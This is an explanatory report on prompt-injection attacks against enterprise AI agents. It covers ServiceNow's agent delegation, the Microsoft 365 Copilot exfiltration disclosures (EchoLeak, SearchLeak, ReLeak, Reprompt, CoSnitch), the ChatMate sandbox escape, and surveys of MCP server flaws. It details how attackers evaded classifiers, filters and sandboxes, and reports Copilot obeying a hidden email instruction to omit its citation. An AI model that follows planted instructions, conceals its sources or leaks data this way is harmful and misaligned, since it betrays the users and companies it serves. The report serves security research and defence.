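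However, when Rahman and Kim tried a separate detector on their reworded attacks, it caught all of them without a false alarm. The acting model had often followed these attacks, so a model whose only job is to look for attacks may catch more. But a purchasing mailbox is full of legitimate instructions to send documents and change details, and a filter strict enough to catch every false one may also block a lot of real work. Ye and colleagues raise the same problem for models trained to treat anything that looks like a dangerous upload as suspect, since users sometimes need to upload things.

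### The ServiceNow case

An outsider's text can also direct agents that never read it. In 2025 Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, demonstrated this in Now Assist, the AI product of the business software company ServiceNow. Now Assist agents can find one another and share work, so an agent that can't complete a task may recruit one that can.

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents. One could read support tickets and categorise them, and the other could read, create and change records. Only an administrator could use them. He also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read other people's. AppOmni describes an attack that went like this:

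1. The ordinary user filed a ticket with an instruction in its description. It told any agent reading the ticket to copy the description of another, confidential ticket into this one, and to find another agent if it couldn't do so itself.
2. The administrator asked the first agent to categorise the new ticket.
3. That agent couldn't change records, so Now Assist brought in the second agent.
4. The second agent copied the confidential text into the ordinary user's ticket, where the user could read it.

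The ticket both carried the attacker's instructions and received the data, so the attacker didn't need to send anything out of the company. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email data to an outside address.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. Restricting the agents to an administrator didn't help either, because the attacker never had to start one. The restriction increased what the attacker could reach, because Now Assist agents use delegated authority by default and so had the administrator's access. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* (2025) explains that each agent passes the identity it runs under to the next agent, which checks it before starting. Here every check would have found an administrator's identity. The second agent was a confused deputy, even though its instructions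 came from another agent.

Three default settings made this possible. The available models supported agent discovery, agents published in the same place joined the same team, and each agent was visible to the others on its team. Costello warned that administrators often didn't realise this. A tester who examined the categorising agent alone would have concluded that it could only read and summarise tickets.

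The security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin has since demonstrated similar attacks on systems connected with several large organisations, including Google and JPMorgan Chase, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026). One agent passes on a malicious instruction as an ordinary task, and a second accepts it because it comes from inside the company. The instruction might have failed if the attacker had sent it to the second agent directly.

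### Design or vulnerability

When Costello reported his findings, ServiceNow said the system was working as designed. It updated its documentation and, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, emailed customers about the risk, but left agent discovery on by default. Costello agreed that this wasn't a bug in the AI. He told The Hacker News (2025) that it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options", which he found alarming.

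ServiceNow had responded differently to another AppOmni discovery, a flaw that let an outsider without a login impersonate a legitimate user. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that the flaw was rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity and that ServiceNow patched it. The impersonation flaw broke a security check. In the agent case, the agents acted with the permissions of the administrator who had started them and called on each other as ServiceNow intended.

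ServiceNow can also point out that the underlying weakness is in language models generally. Security researchers at Unit 42 took this view of an attack they demonstrated on an agent in Amazon's Bedrock platform, calling it an unsolved problem with language models and "not a vulnerability" in the platform. And ServiceNow's customers can protect themselves by putting agents in separate teams, requiring a person to approve sensitive actions, or using role masking, which limits the permissions an agent takes from the user who starts it. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents release notes* (2025) list role masking as an addition in a later update.

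But a weakness that someone could exploit is a vulnerability whatever the designer intended. The access rules barred the ordinary user from reading a ticket, and the user read it anyway. A deployment that keeps these defaults and lets its agents change records without approval is therefore vulnerable if people with little access can write text that the agents read. Whether to call this a product flaw depends mostly on who should fix it. ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance* (2026) promises that agents operate "within the boundaries you define", which leaves the fix to customers. But ServiceNow's defaults connect the agents to each other, so the company seems to bear a good part of the responsibility too.

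Google took a position between the two in a similar case. РБК-Україна's Ukrainian news report *Експерти б'ють на сполох* reports that Pillar Security found an attacker could get a public bot in one of Google's code repositories to summon a second bot with greater access. Google fixed the problem but refused to pay a reward, because an attacker would still have needed to deceive someone and get a person's final approval.

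These accounts describe no theft through the ServiceNow weakness, and the AI Agent Index lists Costello's work as research into a risk, not an incident. AppOmni also sells a product that monitors for such attacks. Still, ServiceNow responded with new documentation, so a company that protects itself only by installing patches would have remained exposed. Costello wants agent discovery to be off by default. He told AdExchanger that the only real fix was to have a person check the agents' work, which he admitted would defeat much of the purpose of automating it.

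## How data leaves: the Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosures of 2025 and 2026

A supplier who tricks the procurement assistant into opening a competitor's contract still needs a way to get the price out, because the price appears only on the buyer's screen. Microsoft 365 Copilot is useful for studying this step because outside researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from it and published how they worked.

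### How an exit works

Data often leaves through ordinary web requests. When a browser loads a picture from a website, it sends the site the picture's address, which can contain almost any text and which the site's owner can log. Suppose the supplier's email gets the procurement assistant to add a picture to its answer, with the competitor's price written into the picture's address. When the buyer's browser requests the picture, the supplier's server logs the price, even if the picture doesn't exist.

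Assistants often write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation that chat software turns into headings, links and pictures. Willison, whose blog has 45 posts about attacks that extract data from chatbots, calls the use of pictures to extract data Markdown exfiltration. Links can also carry data out, but the user has to click them, while the browser loads pictures automatically.

A website can restrict this route with a content security policy, which lists the domains the browser may load images and other material from. If the supplier's server isn't on the list, the browser won't contact it. But some approved services fetch web addresses on their users' behalf. The browser can pass the supplier's address to one of these services, which then contacts the supplier from its own servers, where the policy doesn't apply.

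Preventing an assistant from composing new web addresses may not stop data from leaving either. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) mentions ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT in which the attacker supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT leaked the data one character at a time by requesting the matching addresses.

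### Five attacks on one product

Researchers demonstrated the five attacks below on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version that companies buy. None required an account at the victim's company.

| Attack | What the attacker sent | What the user did | What carried the data out | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | an email | asked Copilot a question | a Teams service that fetches web addresses | January 2025 | by 11 June 2025 |
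| SearchLeak | a link | clicked it | Bing's image search | no date given | early June 2026 |
| ReLeak, pictures | an email | asked Copilot a question | Bing | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, files | an email | asked Copilot a question | background processing of new files | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | an email | asked Copilot a question | the environment where Copilot runs code | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 |

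The researchers call EchoLeak and ReLeak "zero-click" attacks because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click anything. The attack starts when the victim asks Copilot a question and Copilot retrieves the email to help answer it. Needing the victim to use Copilot is little protection in a company whose staff use it all day.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak got past four protections with one email, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). Ravia's team worked at Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security.

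The first protection was a set of classifiers that should have stopped malicious instructions before they reached the model. The researchers wrote the email as if its instructions were for the employee who received it, without mentioning AI, and the classifiers let it through.

Copilot also filtered its answers to remove links and images that pointed outside the company, but the filter missed some of the ways to write a link in Markdown.

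The content security policy remained an obstacle because it let the browser load images only from approved domains, many of them Microsoft's own. The researchers searched these domains for a service that would fetch an outside address. They found one in SharePoint, but it required the victim to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams that required no action from the victim.

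Finally, Copilot normally shows which documents it used, and this might have led the victim to the email. But the email included an instruction never to mention the email, citing compliance reasons, and Copilot followed it.

The attack also depended on Copilot retrieving the email. The researchers made the email long and gave it many sections, each introduced as a guide to a different subject, such as employee onboarding or leave. They expected the search to treat these sections as separate passages, giving the email more chances to match an employee's question. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but doesn't say how often. Once Copilot retrieved it, the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched.

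In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said his team had spent about three months working out how Copilot worked. Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April 2025 and found more problems in May. Gruss thought five months was a very long time for a fix, and attributed the delay partly to how new the problem was to Microsoft's teams.

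He also said that Microsoft had tried to block the attack at several points and failed because AI is "so unpredictable". That explains why the classifiers failed and perhaps why the citation was missing. The other two failures were gaps in fixed rules. The link filter didn't cover every notation, and the list of approved domains included a service that would fetch an attacker's address.

Much of EchoLeak was already known. Bargury (2024) had told the Black Hat security conference that an attack on Copilot needs a way in, control of Copilot's instructions and a way out. Zenity Labs, the research group at Bargury's company, wrote that researchers had known EchoLeak's techniques for 12 to 24 months. It credited EchoLeak with the first demonstrated bypass of Microsoft 365 Copilot's image filter, and that bypass provided the way out.

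### SearchLeak

A year later, the security company Varonis found a way to extract data that only required the victim to click a link. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) explains that the link opened Copilot's enterprise search with a query already filled in, and Copilot followed the query as an instruction. Because the instruction arrived as the user's own search, there was presumably no outside document for Microsoft's filters to flag. Tools that screen for phishing links wouldn't have stopped it either, because the link led to a genuine Microsoft domain.

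The instruction told Copilot to find an email and put its title into a picture's address. Microsoft's software was meant to prevent this by wrapping Copilot's answer so that the browser would show any picture code as plain text. But the software wrapped the answer only once it was complete, and the browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it. By the time the protection took effect, the browser had already requested the picture.

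The request went to Bing, which the content security policy allowed. Bing's image search servers then fetched the attacker's address to analyse the supposed picture, and the email's title arrived in the attacker's log.

An email's subject line can contain a one-time login code. An attacker could use the same method to reach other mail, calendar entries and files that the victim was allowed to open.

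Taler notes that the attack needed all three weaknesses: the query treated as an instruction, the late protection and the fetch through Bing. Microsoft could therefore have stopped SearchLeak by fixing only one, which would have left two that other attacks could use. Taler doesn't say which Microsoft fixed.

Sources give different severity ratings for SearchLeak. Taler writes that Microsoft rated it critical, while Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave it a medium CVSS score, 6.5 out of 10, because the victim had to click. Both can be right if Microsoft assigns the "critical" label separately from the CVSS score. TechRadar reported a rating of 10 out of 10, which is hard to reconcile with the 6.5.

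### ReLeak

In September 2025, Cato Networks bought Aim Security, whose research group had found EchoLeak. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, presents three more attacks on Copilot, which the group found partly by having AI agents write and test malicious prompts.

Each attack began with an email, and Microsoft's protections against prompt injection stopped none of them. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that Copilot didn't follow direct commands but did follow instructions that looked like legitimate requests. Rahman and Kim's agent had the same weakness when it treated a secret as a required checksum.

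The first attack again put confidential data into an image's URL and used Bing to send it out of Copilot. Microsoft had patched SearchLeak in early June 2026, and Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August, so the patch evidently had not blocked every way of sending data out through Bing.

The second attack used Copilot's ability to create documents. The email caused Copilot to create a file with a link whose address contained the confidential data. The file was saved to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's storage services. Microsoft's software then processed the file in the background and requested the link. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the researchers made this work with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.

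The background step could happen after the chat had ended. If a buyer asks the procurement assistant for a spreadsheet comparing steel prices, checking every draft email before it goes out won't prevent the leak, because it can happen without anyone sending the spreadsheet. A tester who watched only the chat would miss the leak too.

The third attack used the code interpreter, which lets Copilot write Python code and run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit the harm the code can do. According to Punto Informatico, Microsoft had documented that this sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic. The researchers found ways around the block, and the code sent data straight to an outside server. The data security company Rubrik had reported an earlier, different escape from the sandbox, ChatMate, in February 2026, and Microsoft fixed it in April, according to Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft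 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*.

Each of the three ReLeak attacks worked independently, so blocking one would not have stopped the other two. The researchers did not demonstrate all three running together.

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives dates that imply Microsoft took between four and seven weeks to fix the code interpreter, and between about 12 and 16 weeks to fix each of the other two. All three fixes were faster than the one for EchoLeak. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

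### Reprompt and CoSnitch

Varonis also found two attacks on the consumer version of Copilot. Like SearchLeak, both started with one click on a link that contained instructions.

Reprompt, an attack Varonis disclosed in January 2026, got past Copilot's protection against leaking data by telling Copilot to do everything twice, because the protection applied only to the first request. The attacker's server could then keep sending new instructions based on Copilot's earlier answers, so nobody could tell from the original link what the attacker was taking. The Hacker News reported that Microsoft had fixed the flaw and that it did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot. But Taler, who worked on both attacks, was later surprised to find that putting instructions in a link also worked in the enterprise search.

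Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an attack that sent data out through Copilot's ability to fetch and summarise web pages. The instructions told Copilot to take data from a connected service, such as the victim's Gmail account, and then "summarise" a web address that contained the data. The attack didn't need a browser to load a picture, and on the network the request looked like any other page fetch by Copilot. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped patches on 18 August 2026.

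### Microsoft's layered defences

When EchoLeak became public, Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw, that no customers had been affected and that it was adding further layers of defence. It described those layers in a July 2025 blog post (Microsoft, 2025). Some help the model keep untrusted text apart from instructions, and some try to detect attacks. Others are meant to limit the damage when an attack gets through, including data governance, user consent and "deterministic blocking" of known methods for getting data out.

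A deterministic block is a fixed rule that doesn't depend on how the model interprets the text. For example, if the chat software never loads external images, it makes no difference how convincing the attacker's email is. This gives exit controls an advantage over detectors, which have to recognise each attack.

This layer's weakness is that it covers only known methods. Cyber Security News names two that Microsoft blocks: inserting pictures and generating malicious links. SearchLeak could still use a picture because the rule took effect too late. The ReLeak code attack needed neither a picture nor a link for anyone to click, so even a perfect rule against both would not have stopped it.

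User consent didn't stop the ReLeak attacks, because the victims never had to approve anything. Asking for consent suits actions that people recognise as risky, such as sending an email. Few people would think to refuse permission for a picture to load, or for Microsoft's own software to process a file in their company's storage.

Microsoft's guidance tells developers to expect that some attacks will succeed and that no single solution is enough. Several layers of defence are useful because one should stop an attack that gets past another, but each of these attacks got past every layer in its way. In EchoLeak, the researchers looked for a gap in one layer at a time, which a patient attacker could also do.

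Ravia writes that, as far as his team knew, no setting available to a company's administrators would have prevented EchoLeak. Companies could still reduce the damage by giving employees access only to the data they needed (least privilege), because the attacker could get only what the victim's Copilot could open.

### Whether Copilot has more exits than before

The ReLeak researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Infosecurity Magazine quotes them as saying that because Copilot is gaining more ways to act, its familiar weakness "gains more ways out".

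The five attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot support this only in part. Three of them got data out by having a Microsoft service fetch a web address disguised as an image. That route already existed when the researchers found EchoLeak, and it only requires Copilot to display an answer. SearchLeak and the first ReLeak attack show that Microsoft had trouble keeping an old route closed, not that Copilot had gained new ones.

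The two other ReLeak attacks fit the claim better, because they depended on Copilot's ability to create files and run code. CoSnitch depended on the ability to fetch web pages, though in the consumer product. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on a security researcher's own blog, describes another way for data to leave Microsoft 365 Copilot, through its preview of HTML, the code used for web pages. Microsoft has since patched that one as well.

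However, a new feature doesn't have to create an exit. The code sandbox was supposed to have no outside connection, and if that had been true, Copilot could have run code without giving data a new way out. But each feature of this kind adds one more restriction that Microsoft has to get right. Cato's conclusion is therefore partly right. Microsoft has more exits to guard as Copilot's abilities grow, but how many are open at a given time also depends on how quickly Microsoft closes them.

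"Too little progress" is harsh but defensible as a judgement of the underlying weakness. More than a year after EchoLeak, an outsider could still steal confidential data with an email that nobody opened. But Copilot had become resistant to direct commands, Microsoft was fixing the flaws faster, and all the exits in the table are now closed.

### What a run of disclosures can prove

A single disclosure proves that a complete attack path existed in a real product with its defences switched on. Microsoft patched all of these flaws, so the evidence that they existed doesn't come only from the companies that found them.

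A series of disclosures can also show that the patches didn't remove the common cause. In EchoLeak and all three ReLeak attacks, Copilot took instructions from an outsider's email. Microsoft closed the routes that researchers reported, and the researchers found others.

The number of disclosures is much weaker evidence that the product is becoming less safe. Suppose an assistant has twenty undiscovered flaws that could leak data in 2025 and another twenty in 2026. If researchers find one in the first year and three in the second, disclosures triple even though the assistant is no less safe. Researchers searched Copilot hard in this period. Varonis alone reported three flaws, the EchoLeak group returned to the product, and AI agents can now try many more prompts than a person could write. The reports also don't establish when each flaw first appeared, and some may have existed for months before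 anyone looked.

For the same reason, Copilot's long list of disclosures doesn't show that it is worse than its competitors. Willison's list of seventeen products included other companies' assistants. He has since discussed a vulnerability in the web-fetching tool of Anthropic's assistant Claude. The tool's design had impressed him because it seemed to prevent this kind of theft.

Commercial interests may also affect which flaws become public and how companies describe them. Varonis and Cato both sell security products, and Ravia's account of EchoLeak recommends Aim's own guardrails as protection. Taler calls SearchLeak a "weapon". *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) goes further and calls ReLeak a "campaign" to steal data from victims, although it was research that Cato had reported to Microsoft. The public CVE records for two of the three ReLeak flaws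 were still empty when Infosecurity Magazine reported on them, so readers had little to compare with Cato's description.

Nobody has reported a customer harmed by any of the attacks in the table. Cato said it knew of none, and Aim had said the same of EchoLeak. This is only modestly reassuring, because the researchers could not see into other companies' systems. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak carries more weight because Microsoft runs the service, but in the statement Goldman quotes, it doesn't explain how it checked. A victim might not notice the theft, because EchoLeak kept the malicious email out of Copilot's citations and the ReLeak file attack could send data after the user had finished.

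The disclosures also provide little evidence of how hard Copilot is to exploit, because researchers publish their successful attempts and rarely their failures. EchoLeak took a skilled team about three months, but the next attacker could reuse much of what that team learned. To find out whether Copilot is becoming easier or harder to exploit, someone would have to test it repeatedly with the same effort and rules, and publish the failures too.

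## Ordinary software flaws around the model

EchoLeak and the later attacks on Copilot all began by getting the model to follow an outsider's instructions. An attacker can often skip that step, because an assistant also needs a web server, a database for its conversations and credentials for other systems, and these can have the same flaws as those in any other application.

### An assistant left in debug mode

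*We don't need to hack your AI Agent to hack your AI*, by Rehme, Piontek and Marx of SRLabs, describes an assistant that a large organisation had put on the public internet. Its server was running in debug mode, which helps developers by showing them the program's internal state when something goes wrong. The researchers sent a malformed request without logging in, and the error page contained the administrator's username and password.

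The researchers could use these to read every conversation users had with the assistant and open every file users had uploaded. The administration pages also displayed users' login tokens for Microsoft's identity service. One token let its holder look up anyone in the organisation's directory, which contained millions of accounts. The researchers never had to send the model a prompt. The organisation has since fixed the flaws.

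The debug-mode case fits SRLabs's wider experience that the easiest way in has been an ordinary mistake. SRLabs's other examples are a service account with too many privileges and an identity token that the assistant shouldn't have held. SRLabs calls the debug-mode case "one case, not a population", and it doesn't say how many deployments it has tested.

News of a similar break-in at the consultancy McKinsey prompted the researchers' work. On 28 February 2026, an autonomous hacking agent built by the security company CodeWall attacked Lilli, McKinsey's internal assistant. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the agent found 22 places where Lilli's software accepted requests without a login, then used SQL injection to get into the database. Within two hours it had access to 46.5 million chat messages in plain text.

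According to CodeWall's (2026) timeline, McKinsey closed the open access points on 2 March, a day after CodeWall emailed it. BeyondMachines' *Autonomous Agent Exploits SQL Injection in McKinsey AI Platform Lilli* reports McKinsey's reply that an outside forensic investigation found no evidence of unauthorised access to client data. Both accounts can be true if the figure of 46.5 million counts the messages the agent could have read, and so measures exposure.

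### How often an attack needs the model

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, collected 2,888 published vulnerabilities in open-source AI components. Five researchers worked out what an attacker would have to do in each case. Most of the vulnerabilities were unrelated to language models. Of the 116 that affected software built around a language model, 41 needed the model to play a part in the attack, while the other 75 could be exploited without it.

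The 41 were more serious, and about half had a critical rating. In 20 of them, the software ran code or formulas the model wrote, so anyone who could influence the model's output could run commands on the machine.

These proportions may not hold for companies' own deployments. Vulnerability databases list flaws in products, so they would omit a server that one company left in debug mode. They would also omit a weakness that the vendor considers part of the design, as ServiceNow did with its agents.

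In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 295 GitHub security advisories. They found no new kind of coding error specific to language models. Of the 100 advisories they labelled by hand, 18% involved prompt injection. The advisories have no field to record whether an attack goes through a model, so a company that relies on them can't easily separate such attacks from ordinary software flaws.

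### Four recurring failures

In July 2026, NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* described what the company's red team had found in six months of assessing agents, most of which people used through a chat. When the team exploited an agent, it typically found the same four failures. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents the team assessed or how many it couldn't exploit.

The most common failure was that agents answered people they shouldn't have. Several held an individual employee's credentials but responded to anyone on the internal network. If the finance director's agent worked this way, a trainee could ask it for the consultancy contracts. The agent would be a confused deputy even without hidden instructions. NVIDIA's team found that agents were much harder to attack when they ignored unauthorised users.

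Many agents could also run arbitrary code. Developers like to give an agent a general command tool because it saves building a separate tool for each task. But an attacker who can steer the agent can use that tool to read any file the agent's account can open. Removing the tool may not be enough if the agent can still write files anywhere, because another program might later run a file the agent has changed. Some companies had a second model check each command, but such checkers tend to approve routine development steps, and a step like installing a package can be enough to run an attacker's code.

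The third failure was unrestricted outgoing traffic. Once attackers can run code, an open network lets them send files to their own server or take direct control of the machine. Where a company had strictly limited this traffic, the red team had to do everything through the agent, which was slower and required new sessions when the agent began to refuse.

The agents could also read passwords and access tokens in plain text. The team found them in configuration files, command histories and environment variables. An attacker who copies a token can use it from another computer, without the agent. Blocking outgoing traffic didn't fully protect these secrets, because the team could lead an agent step by step into displaying them in the chat.

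NVIDIA's team manipulated models, often just by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the system. SRLabs' researchers never needed to, perhaps because they attacked a server from the public internet, while NVIDIA's testers could often talk to the agent directly. Even in NVIDIA's cases, the credentials and network access around the model largely determined how much an attacker could take. NVIDIA therefore recommends controls that the model can't override, such as a fixed list of permitted network destinations.

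### ChatMate

Ori Lahav, a researcher at the security company Rubrik, wanted to know whether an attacker could escape from Copilot's code sandbox, which was supposed to have no internet access. Manipulating the model was only the first step in the ChatMate attack, which he describes in Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026).

The attack started when an employee uploaded a Word document containing hidden instructions and asked Copilot to work on it. The instructions got Copilot to run the attacker's code. Copilot usually refused code that seemed to probe its surroundings, so Lahav disguised his code as a harmless performance test.

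The rest of the attack used conventional software flaws. Inside the sandbox, an ordinary user could edit a script that ran with full administrator rights. From there, the code could contact a service in Azure's container runtime, the software that manages containers (isolated environments) on a host machine. That service didn't require a login or properly check requests. Lahav used it to write files on the host and take control of the machine, which did have internet access.

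At first, this got him only the documents that Copilot sent to the sandbox during that session. He then realised he could also send messages back. An attacker could ask the victim's Copilot a question, read the answer and ask another, using the victim's access to email, files and calendars.

Lahav reported the flaws on 10 February 2026. Microsoft fixed the sandbox script on 19 March and the container runtime in mid-April. The runtime flaw, CVE-2026-32193, had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, and Microsoft paid a $48,000 bounty. Lahav recorded his demonstration after the fix and had to simulate the internet connection, but the bounty is good evidence that the escape had worked.

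He counted five flaws, all in Azure's container services. The runtime flaw also affected Azure customers who didn't use Copilot, but an attacker first needed a way to contact the service from inside the machine. Copilot made the flaw easier to exploit because it ran code on behalf of a document's author, so an attacker could gain that access by persuading an employee to upload a document.

Lahav hit several dead ends while developing the attack and at one point put the project aside for about a month. *Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026), Rubrik's summary for business readers, calls the attack "relatively easy to do", which may be true of repeating it. Lahav couldn't reach other companies' containers because Microsoft's separation between customers held. After the fixes, one of the ReLeak attacks still got data out of the sandbox by another route.

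### The Drift token theft

ChatMate was a researcher's demonstration, but in August 2025 thieves stole data from companies that used Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. For this connection, Drift held OAuth tokens, credentials that let one service act in another without the user's password.

The thieves had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). They later got into Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' tokens. From 8 August to at least 18 August, they used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce, according to Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

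They then searched the exports for more credentials, including passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud services, which Google judged to be their main aim. The exports included support cases, where customers may well have pasted credentials while asking for help. On 9 August the thieves also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Salesloft initially indicated that the campaign had not affected customers without a Salesforce connection. On 28 August, after finding the email theft, Google told all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised.

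Google's Austin Larsen told CyberScoop that he knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them. The true number is probably between these figures, since some of the 700 may have lost nothing and some victims may not have disclosed it.

Google found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform, and the thieves didn't need to trick Drift's chatbot. A Drift customer could have tested the chatbot with hostile prompts without discovering this risk. An audit of the permissions on Drift's tokens might have helped if the customer had then removed access Drift didn't need. The same theft could have happened through a chat product without AI if it held the same tokens.

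### Flaws in MCP servers

MCP servers often hold similar tokens on a company's own computers. The security vendor Pluto Security examined mcp-atlassian, a server with more than four million downloads that connects assistants to the workplace tools Jira and Confluence. In one mode, the server accepted requests from anyone on the same network without a login. Two further flaws let an attacker on that network run code on an employee's machine. The attacker could also use the employee's token to send requests to Jira and Confluence.

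Pluto found another missing login check in nginx-ui, a tool for managing web servers. The main application required a login, but its MCP connection didn't, so an outsider could change the web server's configuration. Reports of real attacks soon followed.

Several studies have tried to measure how common such flaws are. Four examined source code: *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026), *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), *Hunt Them All* (Oliveira and Fiser) and *VIPER-MCP* (2026). Two contacted live servers: *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) and *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026).

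| Study | Servers examined | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 popular ones written in Python | automated code scanners | 86.0% had at least one weakness |
| Kraishan | 14,353 from the public registry | a pattern scanner, corrected by checking a sample by hand | about 7.6% had a high-severity flaw |
| Oliveira and Fiser | about 19,000 code repositories | AI agents, then human review of a sample | about 4% had an exploitable flaw |
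| *VIPER-MCP* | 39,884 code repositories | tracing input to dangerous operations, then generating attacks | 67 servers (0.2%) had previously unknown flaws |
| *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* | 7,973 live servers | checking for authentication | 40.55% offered tools without it |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | active security tests | 68 reportable flaws |

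Much of the range from 0.2% to 86% probably comes from differences in what each study counted. Kumar and colleagues counted a server if their scanners matched a single weakness, while all 67 servers in *VIPER-MCP* had flaws serious enough to receive CVE numbers. Kraishan checked 294 of his own scanner's findings by hand, and only 56% were real. Only 17% were real for command injection, in which an attacker's input runs as a system command. Correcting for these errors reduced his rate of high-severity flaws from 11.1% to about 7.6%.

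Kraishan's rate and Oliveira and Fiser's mostly measure different problems, though the numbers are similar. Most of the servers in Kraishan's 7.6% were open to the network without proper protection. Oliveira and Fiser counted flaws such as SQL injection and excluded missing authentication, because most MCP servers have none.

Their 4% also has an arithmetic problem. Their AI agents produced just over 15,000 suspected flaws. They sampled 2,287 of these, and after further filtering and human review, 93 were found to be exploitable. That is 4.1% of the sampled flaws, but they applied the rate to repositories and estimated that about 770 of the 19,000 were vulnerable. Applying it to all the suspected flaws instead gives about 610 exploitable ones, in at most 610 repositories. The true number could be higher, because the filtering may have discarded real flaws.

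Padilla found that 91.8% of the servers he tested lacked OAuth, but some of those used another kind of protection, such as an access key. In one of his scans, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone use their tools without credentials. That share may overstate the problem, because his method excluded servers that demanded a login at first contact. OAuth doesn't make a server safe, either. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

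None of these rates measures how much confidential data is at risk. A server that offers public weather forecasts may not need a login, but a single server without one could be disastrous if it is connected to a payroll database.

Kraishan also looked for tool poisoning, an attack that hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. Researchers have discussed it a great deal, but he found no cases in 14,353 servers. His scanner could have missed well-disguised cases.

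A server can also change after a company has checked it. Of the 8,900 servers in the registry with more than one version, 370 had moved their connection to a different host while keeping the same name. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine, but MCP doesn't notify companies that have already installed the server of the change. A company could test a server, find nothing wrong and later send its data to a host that nobody has tested.

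## How a deployment is tested, step by step

Suppose the manufacturer hires a team for three weeks to find out whether anyone could use its procurement assistant to get confidential contracts. The assistant has grown since its launch and now has two agents that share a memory. One handles the buyers' email and uses the other to look up contract terms.

### Scope and permission

The manufacturer and the testers first agree in writing which systems the testers may attack, which accounts they may use and when they must stop. For example, testers who find real confidential data might have to report it without copying it. They also choose which attackers to imitate, in this case a supplier who can only send emails and a trainee with a login.

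It's safest to test a copy of the deployment, because a successful attack on the live assistant could send a real contract to a real supplier. The copy needs the same permissions, connectors and settings as the original. If an administrator sets up a test account that can open only a few harmless folders, the test will miss most of the exposure.

The manufacturer can't give permission to attack systems it doesn't own. If the assistant runs on a vendor's service, the vendor's rules apply too. Microsoft, for example, lets customers run penetration tests on their own accounts but forbids them to access another customer's data. When Rahman and Kim tested the ChatGPT product, they used their own account, a fake secret and a destination they owned.

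### The inventory

The testers then list every agent, connector and credential. Many companies already keep a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program. It might show that an agent includes a browser library, but not whether the agent can send an email without approval. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a similar list for what an agent is allowed to do. For each agent, the list records the tools and their side effects, the scope of the credentials, the data sources, what the agent remembers and for how long, which actions need a person's approval, and what the logs contain.

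Their format lets a company mark a field as unknown. A tester should follow up on each unknown field, since a credential whose scope nobody knows may well be too broad. The list also records only what the company believes, so the testers can check it by logging in with each account and seeing what it can access.

They then mark each component as a source, a store or an exit. The procurement assistant's inventory might look like this.

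| Component | Source | Store | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing mailbox | yes, anyone can email it | yes, it holds confidential correspondence | yes, when a buyer sends a draft |
| Contract archive | yes, buyers file suppliers' documents there | yes | no |
| Chat window | no | no | yes, if it loads pictures from outside |
| Link previews | yes, they include text from web pages | no | yes, each preview requests a web address |
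| Shared memory | yes, agents may save text from emails | yes | no |

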